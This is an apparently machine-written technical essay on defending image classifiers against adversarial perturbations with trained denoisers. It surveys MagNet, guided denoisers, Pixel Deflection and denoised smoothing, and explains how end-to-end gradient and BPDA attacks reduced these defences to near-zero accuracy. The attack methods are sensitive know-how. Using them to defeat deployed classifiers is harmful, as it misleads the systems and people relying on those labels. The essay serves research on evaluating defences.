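# Trained denoisers in front of frozen classifiers as a defence against adversarial inputs

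## A denoiser in front of a classifier that stays fixed

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. An adversarial perturbation is a change to those values, usually too slight for a person to notice, chosen to make the classifier return the wrong label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called such changes "small but intentionally worst-case". For example, a perturbed photograph of a panda still looks like a panda to a person, but the network labels it as another animal.

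Most defences change how the classifier learns. Another kind leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a second network, a denoiser, in front of it to clean each image. Neither kind has solved the problem. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) found no single mechanism that deals with every adversarial threat, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports the weakness its title describes.

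### How small is small

A digital photograph stores each pixel as three numbers (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one level becomes 1/255. With a budget of 4/255 per pixel, the attacker may move each number up or down by at most four levels. If a patch of panda fur has a red value of 120, the attacker can set it anywhere from 116 to 124, and can choose separately for each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. This limit on the largest change to any single number is called an ℓ∞ bound. Some papers skip the rescaling. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) gives its budgets in levels, so a budget of ε = 4 there equals 4/255 elsewhere.

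In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) attacked Inception v3, a standard classifier for the ImageNet photograph collection, with two simple gradient methods that changed each pixel by at most four levels. Its accuracy fell from 76.7% to 14.5%.

The other common measure is the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker make either a big change in one place or small changes everywhere. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports results for an ℓ2 budget of 127/255, or about 0.5. An attacker could use all of it to move one number by 127 levels. Spread evenly over the 224-by-224 image, the same budget moves each number by about a third of a level, which is less than an ordinary image file can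 record. Moving every number by four levels gives an ℓ2 length of 6.1, about twelve times the budget. The "4/255" in one paper and the "127/255" in another are therefore on different scales.

Real attackers don't have to respect either bound. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that norm-bounded attacks match real threats poorly, but defend their use because a system that fails against a bounded attacker will almost certainly fail against a less restricted one.

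### What the defender trains

The denoiser D takes an image x and returns an image of the same size, so its output can go straight into the classifier f. Together they form the pipeline f(D(x)). The defender trains the weights of D and leaves the weights of f unchanged. Training may still use f. Salman and colleagues compute gradients back through the classifier to find which corrections to the image would restore its label, then update only the denoiser.

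The usual alternative to keeping the classifier fixed is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Each training step runs an attack to find the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss, then updates the weights to reduce that loss. Mądry and colleagues also found that the network has to be considerably larger than one that only handles clean images. Someone who already has a large, well-tested classifier can avoid starting again with all this computation by keeping it fixed.

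There are reasons besides cost to keep the classifier fixed. Salman and colleagues consider a company that sells image classification through an API, which accepts pictures over the internet and returns labels. The company might want to offer a robust version without having to maintain, retrain and validate two separate models. Its customers may be content with the service on ordinary pictures but want added protection, and they can't retrain the model because they have no access to it. They can run a denoiser on their own side of the connection, but they can't add an adapter, which is a small trainable module inside the frozen model.

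### What the attacker knows

In an oblivious attack, the attacker has the classifier's weights but doesn't know about the denoiser, and so computes a perturbation on f alone. A query-only attacker can send images to the pipeline and read its outputs. That is enough to estimate gradients numerically, or to train a substitute model and attack that instead, since inputs that fool the substitute often fool the original too (this is known as transfer). An attacker with full knowledge has the weights of both D and f and can treat the pipeline as a single network. An adaptive attack is one designed with the defence in mind and aimed at the whole pipeline.

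Published labels for these situations are inconsistent. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticises the overloading of words such as "white-box" and "grey-box". For example, an attacker may know everything about f and nothing about D. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, call this a black-box attack. Liao and colleagues call it a white-box attack, but admit in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, use "zero-knowledge" for an attacker unaware of the defence. When a paper on denoisers claims white-box robustness, it is worth checking which network the attack ran on.

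Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying the oblivious attacker except as a minimum test that any defence must pass. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows how it works. The defender may keep small secrets that are easy to replace, such as random numbers drawn fresh for each input, but may not rely on keeping the denoiser's design secret. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says that giving the attacker full knowledge is now the most common evaluation setting in the field, because it permits the strongest attacks.

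### Projected gradient descent and three kinds of accuracy

The standard attack with full knowledge is projected gradient descent. Applied to a pipeline, the update rule that Mądry and colleagues use becomes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x} L(f(D(x^{t})),\,y)\big)$$

Here x is the original picture, y is its true label, and L is the loss, which grows as the pipeline's output gets more wrong. The attack starts from a random point within the budget S around x. It computes the gradient, which gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel value, and moves each value a small step α in that direction. The projection Π then brings the picture back within the budget if the step took it outside. For an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, this means clipping each pixel value to within four levels of the original. The attack repeats this for tens or hundreds of steps, often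 from several random starts. Removing D from the formula gives an oblivious attack.

Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But their evidence comes from classifiers without a front end, and a front end can make the gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the perturbations that fool the classifier. Carlini and colleagues treat this effect, gradient masking, as a typical reason why ready-made attacks fail against new defences.

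Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the pipeline labels correctly. It matters here because a denoiser alters harmless pictures too. Robust accuracy is the share that the pipeline still labels correctly after a particular attack is run on each one. A picture is safe only if every point within the budget receives the right label, but an attack tests only a few of those points. When an attack fails, the picture counts as a success for the defence, even if a better search would have found a harmful perturbation. Measured robust accuracy can therefore only overstate security, and a better attack may lower the figure but cannot raise it.

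Certified accuracy errs in the other direction. It is the share of test pictures that the pipeline labels correctly and for which a proof rules out any change of answer within a stated radius. A proof technique may fail on pictures that are in fact safe, so the certified figure is a floor. For one pipeline and one budget, the order is

certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy.

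The middle term is usually impossible to compute. Carlini and colleagues point out that a certificate covers only the specific pictures tested and proves nothing about new ones.

### Two different jobs

One obvious job for a denoiser is to remove the attacker's perturbation. Liao and colleagues' high-level representation guided denoiser is trained on adversarial images to do this. But the defender trains D on whatever perturbations are available, and the attacker then looks at the finished D and picks a perturbation that it handles badly.

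Alternatively, the defender can add random noise to the picture and use the denoiser to remove it. This is done for randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes a majority vote, and derives from the vote a radius within which the answer can't change. An ordinary classifier copes poorly with such noise, so the denoiser cleans each copy first. Salman and colleagues write that their denoisers "are not intended to remove the adversarial noise". The added noise is also much larger than the adversarial noise in the panda example. Their main experiments use Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, or about 64 levels per number, compared with four for the panda.

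The defender draws this noise, so the defender knows its distribution exactly and the attacker can't influence it. The attacker's changes to the picture may well survive the denoising, but the guarantee comes from the vote, and a better denoiser makes the vote more lopsided and the radius larger. The second kind of denoiser therefore faces a fixed statistical problem that better engineering can make progress on, unlike the first kind, which has to withstand an attacker who chooses the attack after the defence is fixed.

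### The first attempts

Liao and colleagues credit Gu and Rigazio's *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) with the idea of using denoising autoencoders as a defence. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, in this case after passing it through a narrow middle layer. A denoising autoencoder learns to recover the clean input from a corrupted one. Gu and Rigazio worked with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They attacked four classifiers until the error rate was close to 100%, then trained autoencoders to map the attacked digits back to the originals and to return clean digits unchanged.

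The autoencoder worked very well against these ready-made attacks. It cut the classifiers' error rates on attacked digits to between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when it had been trained on attacks against a different classifier. Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and classifier as one network. These attacks succeeded with an average distortion of 0.038 to 0.051, compared with 0.084 to 0.098 for the classifiers alone, so the autoencoder had made the classifiers easier to fool for an attacker who knew about it. They suggest this is because the autoencoder learns without any knowledge of the classification task and adds blind spots of its own.

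Gu and Rigazio also tried an autoencoder trained only on Gaussian noise. It reduced the error on attacked digits to between 4.9% and 11.5%, but had the same weakness when the attacker targeted the autoencoder and classifier together. Although it was trained on Gaussian noise, its job was still to remove the attacker's perturbation, because Gu and Rigazio didn't add noise to the test images or take a vote over the classifier's predictions. They concluded that robustness requires end-to-end training, so they gave up the frozen classifier and trained one with a smoothness penalty.

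Meng and Chen returned to the idea three years later with MagNet, which leaves the classifier unchanged, reads only its final output, and trains its autoencoders without adversarial examples. A detector rejects any picture that the autoencoder reproduces badly, on the assumption that it lies far from normal data. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, further detectors compare the classifier's outputs for the original picture and the autoencoder's reconstruction, and reject the picture if they differ too much. A reformer then passes the remaining pictures through an autoencoder and sends the results to the classifier.

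On CIFAR-10, MagNet lowered clean accuracy from 90.6% to 86.8%. Under a strong ℓ2 attack that reduced the bare classifier to 0%, MagNet scored 93.7%. This is higher than its clean accuracy because Meng and Chen count a rejected adversarial picture as a correct decision. These attacks were also oblivious. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information for Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces* (2018) cites a finding that, even in this setting, MagNet does less well against attacks that minimise the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes.

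When Meng and Chen tested an attacker who knows the reformer, with the detectors switched off, accuracy fell to between 0.0% and 0.1%. In response, they trained eight autoencoders and picked one at random for each test, which brought accuracy back to about 81%. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because each attack was built on only one autoencoder. It almost always succeeded against that one but failed about 92% of the time against each of the other seven. The random pick avoids the attacked autoencoder seven times in eight, so the expected accuracy is seven eighths of 92%, or about 81%. Meng and Chen did not test an attack aimed at several autoencoders at once.

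Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, attacked MagNet under its own threat model, in which the attacker knows how the defence works but not its weights. They trained 32 autoencoders, searched for perturbations that defeated all of them at once, and tested the results against a defence with 16 autoencoders they had not used in the search. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST digits and 100% of CIFAR-10 pictures. MagNet made the attack slightly harder, raising the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

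## Training a denoiser on adversarial images

Meng and Chen trained MagNet's autoencoders without any attacked pictures. In the same year, Liao and colleagues attacked tens of thousands of photographs, kept the originals, and trained a denoiser to turn each attacked picture back into one that the classifier would label correctly. Their photographs came from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories and is a much harder setting than the handwritten digits Gu and Rigazio used. Attacks computed through the denoiser later cut the defence's accuracy to 0%, but researchers still use the kind of loss function it was trained with.

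Denoising was an obvious defence to try. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) point out that many adversarial perturbations look like high-frequency noise, which image filters are good at removing. They add that the perturbations may look this way because the eye notices fine detail more, since a blurred perturbation often still has much coarse structure. A filter that removes only the fine detail would leave that structure in place.

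### The network and its training set

An autoencoder's narrow middle layer loses some of the detail in a photograph. When Liao and colleagues put a convolutional autoencoder in front of Inception v3, the classifier's accuracy on clean images dropped from 76.7% to 58.3%.

They replaced it with a U-net, a design that other researchers had introduced for medical images. Five blocks of small filters process the picture on the way down, and four of them each halve its width and height. Four blocks on the way up each double the width and height again, and each also receives a copy of the features computed at the same scale on the way down. These links carry fine detail past the narrow middle, so the network doesn't have to rebuild it from low-resolution features.

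The U-net also has a different output. It estimates the noise, and the denoiser subtracts that estimate from the attacked picture x\*:

$$\hat{x} = x^{*} - d\hat{x}$$

To leave a harmless picture alone, the network only has to output values near zero. With the U-net in front, clean accuracy was 75.3%.

For training, Liao and colleagues took 30 photographs from each ImageNet category, 30,000 in all, and attacked each one in seven ways, which gave 210,000 training pictures. Four attacks used the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the full budget in a single step, in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss. Their targets were Inception v3, two other standard classifiers, and all three together. The other three attacks took two, four or eight smaller steps against all three classifiers. The researchers drew the budget for each training example at random from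 the whole numbers 1 to 16 (out of 255).

The tests used 10,000 other photographs, with budgets of 4 and 16. The test set called white-box contains single-step attacks on Inception v3 and four-step attacks on the three classifiers together. Both kinds of attack also appear in the training set, so only the photographs are new. The black-box set uses the same two methods on Inception v4, which was not used in training.

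None of these attacks took the denoiser into account, so even the "white-box" ones were oblivious, as the paper's own footnote concedes.

### Why the pixel loss fails

The simplest training loss is the distance between the denoised picture and the clean one, added up over all pixel values:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_1$$

Liao and colleagues call a denoiser trained this way a pixel-guided denoiser (PGD). Elsewhere in the field, PGD stands for projected gradient descent.

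The pixel-guided denoiser succeeded by its own measure, distance from the clean picture. At a budget of 16, it cut the average distance from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy on these pictures fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%. At a budget of 4, accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 20.0%. The plain autoencoder left the pictures at budget 4 more than twice as far from their originals as the U-net did, but the classifier got 51.4% of them right.

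To explain this mismatch, Liao and colleagues followed the leftover noise through the classifier. They write f_l(x) for the list of values that layer l computes from picture x, and define the perturbation level of an altered picture x_p at that layer as

$$E_l(x_p, x) = \frac{\lVert f_l(x_p) - f_l(x) \rVert_1}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert_1}$$

A level of 0.1 means the disturbance is a tenth as large as the signal. They averaged the level over 30 pictures attacked with a budget of 16. The pixel-guided denoiser greatly reduced the disturbance in the pixels, but what remained grew from layer to layer. At the top of the classifier, it was close to the level for attacked pictures with no defence and far above the level for pictures with random noise. They call this growth the error amplification effect.

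A comparison of the true perturbation with the pixel-guided denoiser's estimate shows that the denoiser systematically underestimates the perturbation, so part of the original attack stays in the picture at lower strength. This may explain why the residue is so harmful. If the denoiser removes three quarters of a 16-level attack, about four levels remain, in roughly the directions that the attacker chose. A purpose-built attack of four levels is enough to reduce Inception v3's accuracy to 14.5%. Random noise of the same size does less harm because it isn't coordinated in this way, and much of its effect cancels out.

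### Measuring the error inside the classifier

If the damage appears in the upper layers, the loss can measure it there. Liao and colleagues run the clean picture and the denoised picture through the frozen classifier and compare the results at a high layer l:

$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert_1$$

Training still changes only the denoiser, and the U-net is the same as before. They tried three versions of this training:

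- The feature-guided denoiser compares the outputs of the last convolutional layer, which still hold a coarse map of what is where in the picture.
- The logit-guided denoiser compares the logits, the 1,000 category scores that the classifier computes just before it turns them into probabilities.
- The class-label-guided denoiser drops the comparison with the clean picture and uses the classifier's ordinary loss on the true label. It is the only version that needs labelled photographs.

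The baseline is an Inception v3 from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which trains the classifier itself on attacks computed against several models. In the results below, the oblivious columns show the denoiser paper's "white-box" test, and the transfer columns show the attacks computed on Inception v4.

| Defence | Clean | Oblivious, 4/255 | Oblivious, 16/255 | Transfer, 4/255 | Transfer, 16/255 |
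|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-guided | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Feature-guided | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logit-guided | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Class-label-guided | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the denoiser's loss from pixel-guided to logit-guided reduced the drop in the classifier's accuracy under an attack of size 4 from 55 percentage points to one. The perturbation at the last layer also fell, to almost the level of random noise. Liao and colleagues consider the differences among the three high-level losses insignificant and use the logit-guided version as their default.

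In the class-label row, though, the classifier does better on attacked pictures (75.8%) than on clean ones (74.9%) at a budget of 4. This may be due to label leaking, a term the paper uses in its discussion of earlier work. An attack computed from the true label leaves a trace of that label in the picture, and a denoiser trained on labels could learn to exploit it. The label-trained denoiser's advantage over the logit-guided version disappears in the transfer columns, where the attacks come from an unfamiliar classifier.

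The denoiser also needed much less training than the adversarially trained classifier. It took fewer than 30 passes over 210,000 images, or about 6 million image presentations, whereas the classifier took about 200 passes over 1.2 million images, or 240 million presentations. Liao and colleagues conclude that learning to denoise is much easier than learning to classify and resist attacks at once.

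This comparison favours the denoiser. According to the paper, adversarial training on ImageNet used only single-step attacks at the time, while the denoiser's training set included the four-step method used in both test sets. The table shows only that a denoiser can learn to undo attacks known in advance with little downside.

### A perturbation that helps the classifier

The logit-guided denoiser doesn't actually clean the picture. Its output contains more pixel noise, measured against the clean original, than the attacked picture did.

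For each pixel value, Liao and colleagues plotted the perturbation that the denoiser subtracted, dx̂ = x\* − x̂, against the perturbation that the attacker added, dx\* = x\* − x. A perfect denoiser would put every point on the line dx̂ = dx\*. They fitted a line dx̂ = k dx\* to each denoiser's results. The slope k was below 1 for the pixel-guided denoiser, which is the underestimate described above. It was above 1 for the logit-guided denoiser, with a wide scatter around the line.

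A slope above 1 means that the denoiser overshoots. If the attacker raised a value by 10 levels, the denoiser might subtract 12 and leave it 2 levels below where it started. The picture then carries a weak perturbation in the opposite direction to the attack. The scatter adds further changes that don't follow the attacker's perturbation. Yet the classifier labels the result correctly far more often. Liao and colleagues conclude that the denoiser both removes part of the harmful perturbation and adds a favourable one, and they call it an "anti-adversarial transformer".

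The loss function allows the denoiser to add a favourable perturbation because it compares only 1,000 category scores, while a photograph holds well over 100,000 pixel values. Many different pictures would therefore satisfy the loss equally well, and it does not favour the one that looks cleanest. The same denoiser also protected a different classifier and categories missing from its training set, so the favourable perturbation is not specific to one classifier.

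The same effect occurs without an attacker in image restoration for machines. *Noise-Free One-Step LoRA for Task-Driven Image Restoration with Diffusion Priors* (2026) describes a method for repairing degraded photographs so that another network can recognise what is in them. It reports that peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel accuracy, can be a poor predictor of that network's performance. In one example, the recognition network fails on the original high-quality photograph, which suggests that restoration can make a picture easier for a network to recognise than the original.

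Some recent defences add a helpful perturbation to the input. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) defends systems that check whether a recording comes from the claimed speaker. It keeps the verification system frozen and uses pairs of genuine and attacked recordings to train a network that predicts beneficial noise. The defence then mixes this noise with the incoming recording. An optional diffusion model, a generative model that removes noise step by step, then processes the result.

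The denoiser's helpful perturbation works because small, well-chosen pixel changes can steer the classifier, which is the same weakness the attacker exploits. An attacker who knows the denoiser can search for inputs that make it add a harmful perturbation instead.

### The 2017 competition

The denoiser's best-known success came in a contest that Google Brain ran for the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference. Kurakin and colleagues, who include the organisers and several of the leading teams, describe the rules. Teams submitted programs that either attacked or classified pictures. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 unpublished photographs, with budgets of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255, then ran every defence on the results. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks.

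The attack programs could not access or query the defences, so they had to produce images that would fool an unknown classifier. The contest therefore measured resistance to transferred attacks. Liao and colleagues defend this emphasis by arguing that attackers with full knowledge are less likely in practical systems. But the contest also left out attackers who can only query the model, and anyone running a public API has to expect them.

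Their entry used the feature-guided loss. They chose four pretrained classifiers, trained a separate denoiser for each on 14 kinds of attack, and averaged the four sets of logits. It came first among 107 defences with a score of 95.3%, against the runner-up's 92.4%, and was the fastest of the top five. Two of the four classifiers had already gone through ensemble adversarial training, so the result was not due to the denoisers alone. The team also won both attack tracks, and its untargeted attack, which aims for any wrong label, succeeded 78% of the time across the defences.

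The organisers also computed each defence's accuracy against its single most damaging attack. The winner scored 11.8% on this measure, and the highest figure in the contest was 53.6%, from an entry that ranked only 24th by average accuracy. Judging by the published scores, 145 attacks counted towards the final result, so an attack that cuts a defence's accuracy from 95% to 12% lowers its average by only about 0.6 of a point.

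The average also depends on the attacks other teams enter. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that its Inception-ResNet classifier led the first development round with 95.3%, the same score that later won the final. The organisers used that classifier as a baseline. By the final round the attacks had improved, and it came 56th with 77.3%. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that denoising and similar preprocessing methods can work in practice against an attacker who can't see them, but fail against one who knows about them.

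### Feature-guided losses in 2025 and 2026

Comparing pictures through a network's features is now common well beyond adversarial defence. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) describes a line of restoration methods that do this. One of them, SR4IR (2024), is trained to sharpen low-resolution pictures using a loss on the features of the network that will process them. These methods deal with natural degradation, not damage chosen to exploit the restorer.

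Among defences, the closest recent relative is the denoiser that Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, put in front of frozen image encoders such as CLIP. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers (its features) that a classifier or a multimodal language model can then use. The denoiser is again a U-net, with about 10 million parameters, but it trains on random Gaussian noise η instead of attacks. Its loss combines the two approaches that Liao and colleagues treated as alternatives:

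$$L = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(f(D(x+\eta)),\, f(x)\big)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - D(x+\eta) \rVert$$

The cosine equals 1 when the features of the denoised and clean pictures point in the same direction, so the first part of the loss penalises any difference in direction. The last term, a pixel loss with weight λ, discourages the denoiser from adding pixel noise, which the logit-guided denoiser was free to do.

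Xia and colleagues tested the denoiser on a 50-category subset of ImageNet with CLIP as the encoder. Adding the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 45.3% to 70.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, and from 6.6% to 46.7% at a radius of 1. The experiment compares accuracy with and without the denoiser, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain comes from the feature term.

Other attacks had full access to the encoder and everything added to it, including the denoiser. At an ℓ2 budget of 8, CLIP's features stayed reasonably close to the clean ones (a cosine similarity above 0.5) for 79.8% of images under projected gradient descent. A stronger attack that adapts its step size cut this to 5.4%.

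*RemedyGS* (2025) protects software that builds three-dimensional scenes from photographs against images designed to make it use more computation. Squared pixel error alone made the purified images too smooth, so *RemedyGS* adds a perceptual loss, which compares the features that a pretrained network computes from the purified and clean images. It also adds a second network that learns to tell purified images from clean ones.

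The pixel-style loss is still used. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) defends classifiers that identify how a radio signal is modulated. It trains its denoiser on clean signals with a squared-error loss that doesn't use the classifier, then applies it directly to attacked signals.

*AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses a similar class-label loss, fine-tuning a purification model with the classifier's loss on the true label. But it computes its training attacks on the purifier and classifier together, whereas Liao and colleagues computed theirs on classifiers alone.

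## Attacks computed through the denoiser

Training a guided denoiser already includes most of the computation needed to attack it, because training propagates gradients back through the classifier and into the denoiser. An attacker with the same two networks can propagate the gradients further, to the pixels of the input image, and use them to alter the image. When two groups did this in 2018, accuracy fell from about 75% to 0%.

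### The gradient of the whole pipeline

The attacker needs only the chain rule from calculus. If z = D(x) is the denoised picture, the gradient of the pipeline's loss is

$$\nabla_x L(f(D(x)),\,y) = J_D(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(f(z),\,y)\Big|_{z=D(x)}$$

The right-hand factor is the classifier's own gradient at the denoised picture. The other factor, J_D(x), is the denoiser's Jacobian, a table of how much each value in the denoised picture changes with each value in the incoming picture. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this table would have about 23 billion entries, but it doesn't have to be written out because standard software passes the gradient back through the denoiser layer by layer, as in training.

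An oblivious attacker leaves out the denoiser's Jacobian and also computes the classifier's gradient at x, an image the classifier never receives. Unsurprisingly, the resulting perturbation often fails.

The formula lets the attacker compute a gradient, but it doesn't guarantee a successful attack. If a denoiser cancelled every harmful change, the gradient would be zero and give the attacker no direction to follow. A small example shows why even a very good denoiser doesn't cancel them all.

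### A perturbation that runs along the data

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and every genuine picture lies on the line x₁ = −x₂. The classifier computes the score 3x₁ + x₂, and for the picture in question a positive score gives the right label. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1, and we assume, as with photographs, that so small a change doesn't alter the true label. The denoiser moves any input to the nearest point on the line:

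$$D(x_1, x_2) = \left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{2},\ \frac{x_2 - x_1}{2}\right)$$

It leaves genuine pictures alone and removes everything that points away from the line.

| Case | Input | What the classifier receives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | (0.075, −0.075) | (0.075, −0.075) | 0.15 |
| Attack on the classifier, no denoiser | (−0.025, −0.175) | (−0.025, −0.175) | −0.25 |
| Same attack, with the denoiser | (−0.025, −0.175) | (0.075, −0.075) | 0.15 |
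| Adaptive attack, with the denoiser | (−0.025, 0.025) | (−0.025, 0.025) | −0.05 |

The classifier's gradient is (3, 1), so an attacker who ignores the denoiser lowers both pixels by 0.1. This perturbation is perpendicular to the line, so the projection removes all of it.

The adaptive attacker substitutes the denoiser's output into the score, which simplifies to x₁ − x₂. Its gradient is (1, −1). The chain rule gives the same result by applying the projection to (3, 1). The attacker therefore lowers the first pixel and raises the second. The result lies on the line, so the denoiser returns it unchanged and the classifier gets it wrong.

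The projection helps a little by halving the most an attacker can lower the score, from 0.4 to 0.2. A picture with a clean score of 0.3 would therefore be safe with the denoiser and unsafe without it. But even a perfect projection cannot remove a perturbation that runs along the data, because the denoiser cannot distinguish the attacked picture from a genuine one and would have to move genuine pictures too if it moved the attacked one back.

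Real image models have the same weakness. Defense-GAN protects a classifier of handwritten digits by replacing each input with the closest image that a generative network can produce. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that a search restricted to images this network can produce always found adversarial digits. If Defense-GAN always found the closest image, it would return these digits unchanged. Their average distortion was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for attacks on the undefended classifier.

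The actual Defense-GAN resisted them because its search for the closest image is imprecise and shifts the digits slightly. A different attack cut its accuracy to 55%.

Detectors based on the same idea do no better. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used a generative model to flag improbable pictures. With the threshold set to flag 1% of genuine CIFAR-10 pictures, the detector caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial ones. When the attack was also optimised to make the pictures probable under the model, the detector caught none, and the model rated the attacked pictures as more probable than the originals.

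### Results on the guided denoiser

Uesato and colleagues reproduced the guided denoiser's original test, which used attacks computed on the classifier alone. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, the defended classifier kept 75% accuracy. When they treated the denoiser and classifier as a single network and attacked it with projected gradient descent, accuracy fell to 0% at the same budget.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the denoiser using its designers' released code and trained weights. They ran unmodified projected gradient descent end to end at a budget of 4/255, which reduced accuracy to 0%. The logit-guided version had originally scored 75.2% at that budget.

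They also tried a targeted attack, in which the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, here at random. It succeeded 100% of the time. This is a stronger result than success with an untargeted attack, because ImageNet has many near-identical categories and an untargeted attack can succeed just by getting a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman.

### Whether an oblivious attacker is worth defending against

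Liao and colleagues hold that white-box attacks are rare in practice. Athalye and Carlini reply that security against oblivious attacks "is not useful". Many published schemes already had this kind of security, and any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place.

The two sides are partly arguing about different assumptions. An attacker may well find it hard to obtain a company's private weights, but the denoiser's tests also relied on the attacker not knowing it was there, which is a much stronger assumption. Athalye and Carlini point out that even in the black-box setting, the attacker may know about the defence and lacks only its exact parameters. Such an attacker can train similar denoisers and attack those, which is how Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet. If the denoiser is publicly released, the attacker has access to its weights too.

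Uesato and colleagues judge the guided denoiser more favourably, counting it as progress against black-box attacks. Yet one of their own methods, SPSA, suggests that an attacker could do a lot without access to the weights. SPSA estimates the gradient from the pipeline's outputs by adding a small random pattern to the original picture, subtracting the same pattern from the original, and comparing the scores of the two resulting pictures. The difference shows whether moving along that pattern helps the attack, and averaging over many patterns gives a usable direction.

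Some researchers had proposed JPEG compression as a defence because it discards fine detail. At a budget of 2/255, a front end that compresses each picture kept 15% accuracy against attacks on the bare classifier and 0% against SPSA. SPSA needs the category scores, which not every API returns. It is also far slower than an attack with real gradients, so a limit on queries would hinder it.

On balance, Athalye and Carlini have the stronger argument. A defence that depends on nobody suspecting it exists stops protecting a deployed system once someone does, even if attackers with full knowledge are rare.

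### Pixel Deflection and the missing gradient

A defender might try to stop attacks that rely on the chain rule by using a front end that has no derivative. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) said they avoided differentiable transformations because attackers can easily get around them "by 'differentiating through them'".

Pixel Deflection picks a pixel at random and overwrites it with another pixel from a small square around it. It does this 100 times, which changes about 0.1% of a typical picture. The random choice is weighted towards pixels outside the main object, because the classifier depends less on those, while attacks tend to spread their changes over the whole picture. A wavelet filter then splits the picture into patterns of different sizes, weakens the faint ones and reassembles the picture. Pixel Deflection sits in front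 of a frozen classifier, as a trained denoiser does, but it has no trained denoising network.

Prakash and colleagues tested six attacks on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, counting only images it had labelled correctly before the attack. Accuracy under attack ranged from 4.8% to 26.3% without the defence, and from 81.5% to 98.0% with a majority vote over ten random runs of the defence. The attacks used the classifier's weights but didn't account for the deflection. The researchers left out projected gradient descent, saying it doesn't scale well to large images.

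Athalye and Carlini used this attack, handling the missing derivative with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a method from *Obfuscated Gradients*. The attacker runs the real front end on the forward pass, so the classifier receives exactly the input it would in use. On the backward pass, where the front end has no useful derivative, the attacker substitutes the derivative of a similar, differentiable function.

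Most denoisers return something close to their input, so the simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Its Jacobian drops out of the chain rule, leaving

$$\nabla_x L(f(D(x)),\,y) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z),\,y)\Big|_{z=D(x)}$$

This attack differs from the oblivious attack only in that the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the denoised picture instead of the incoming one. If the denoiser removes part of the perturbation, the next gradient reflects that, and the attacker can adjust the perturbation again. Each step is slightly wrong because the backward pass treats the denoiser as the identity, so the attack usually needs more steps.

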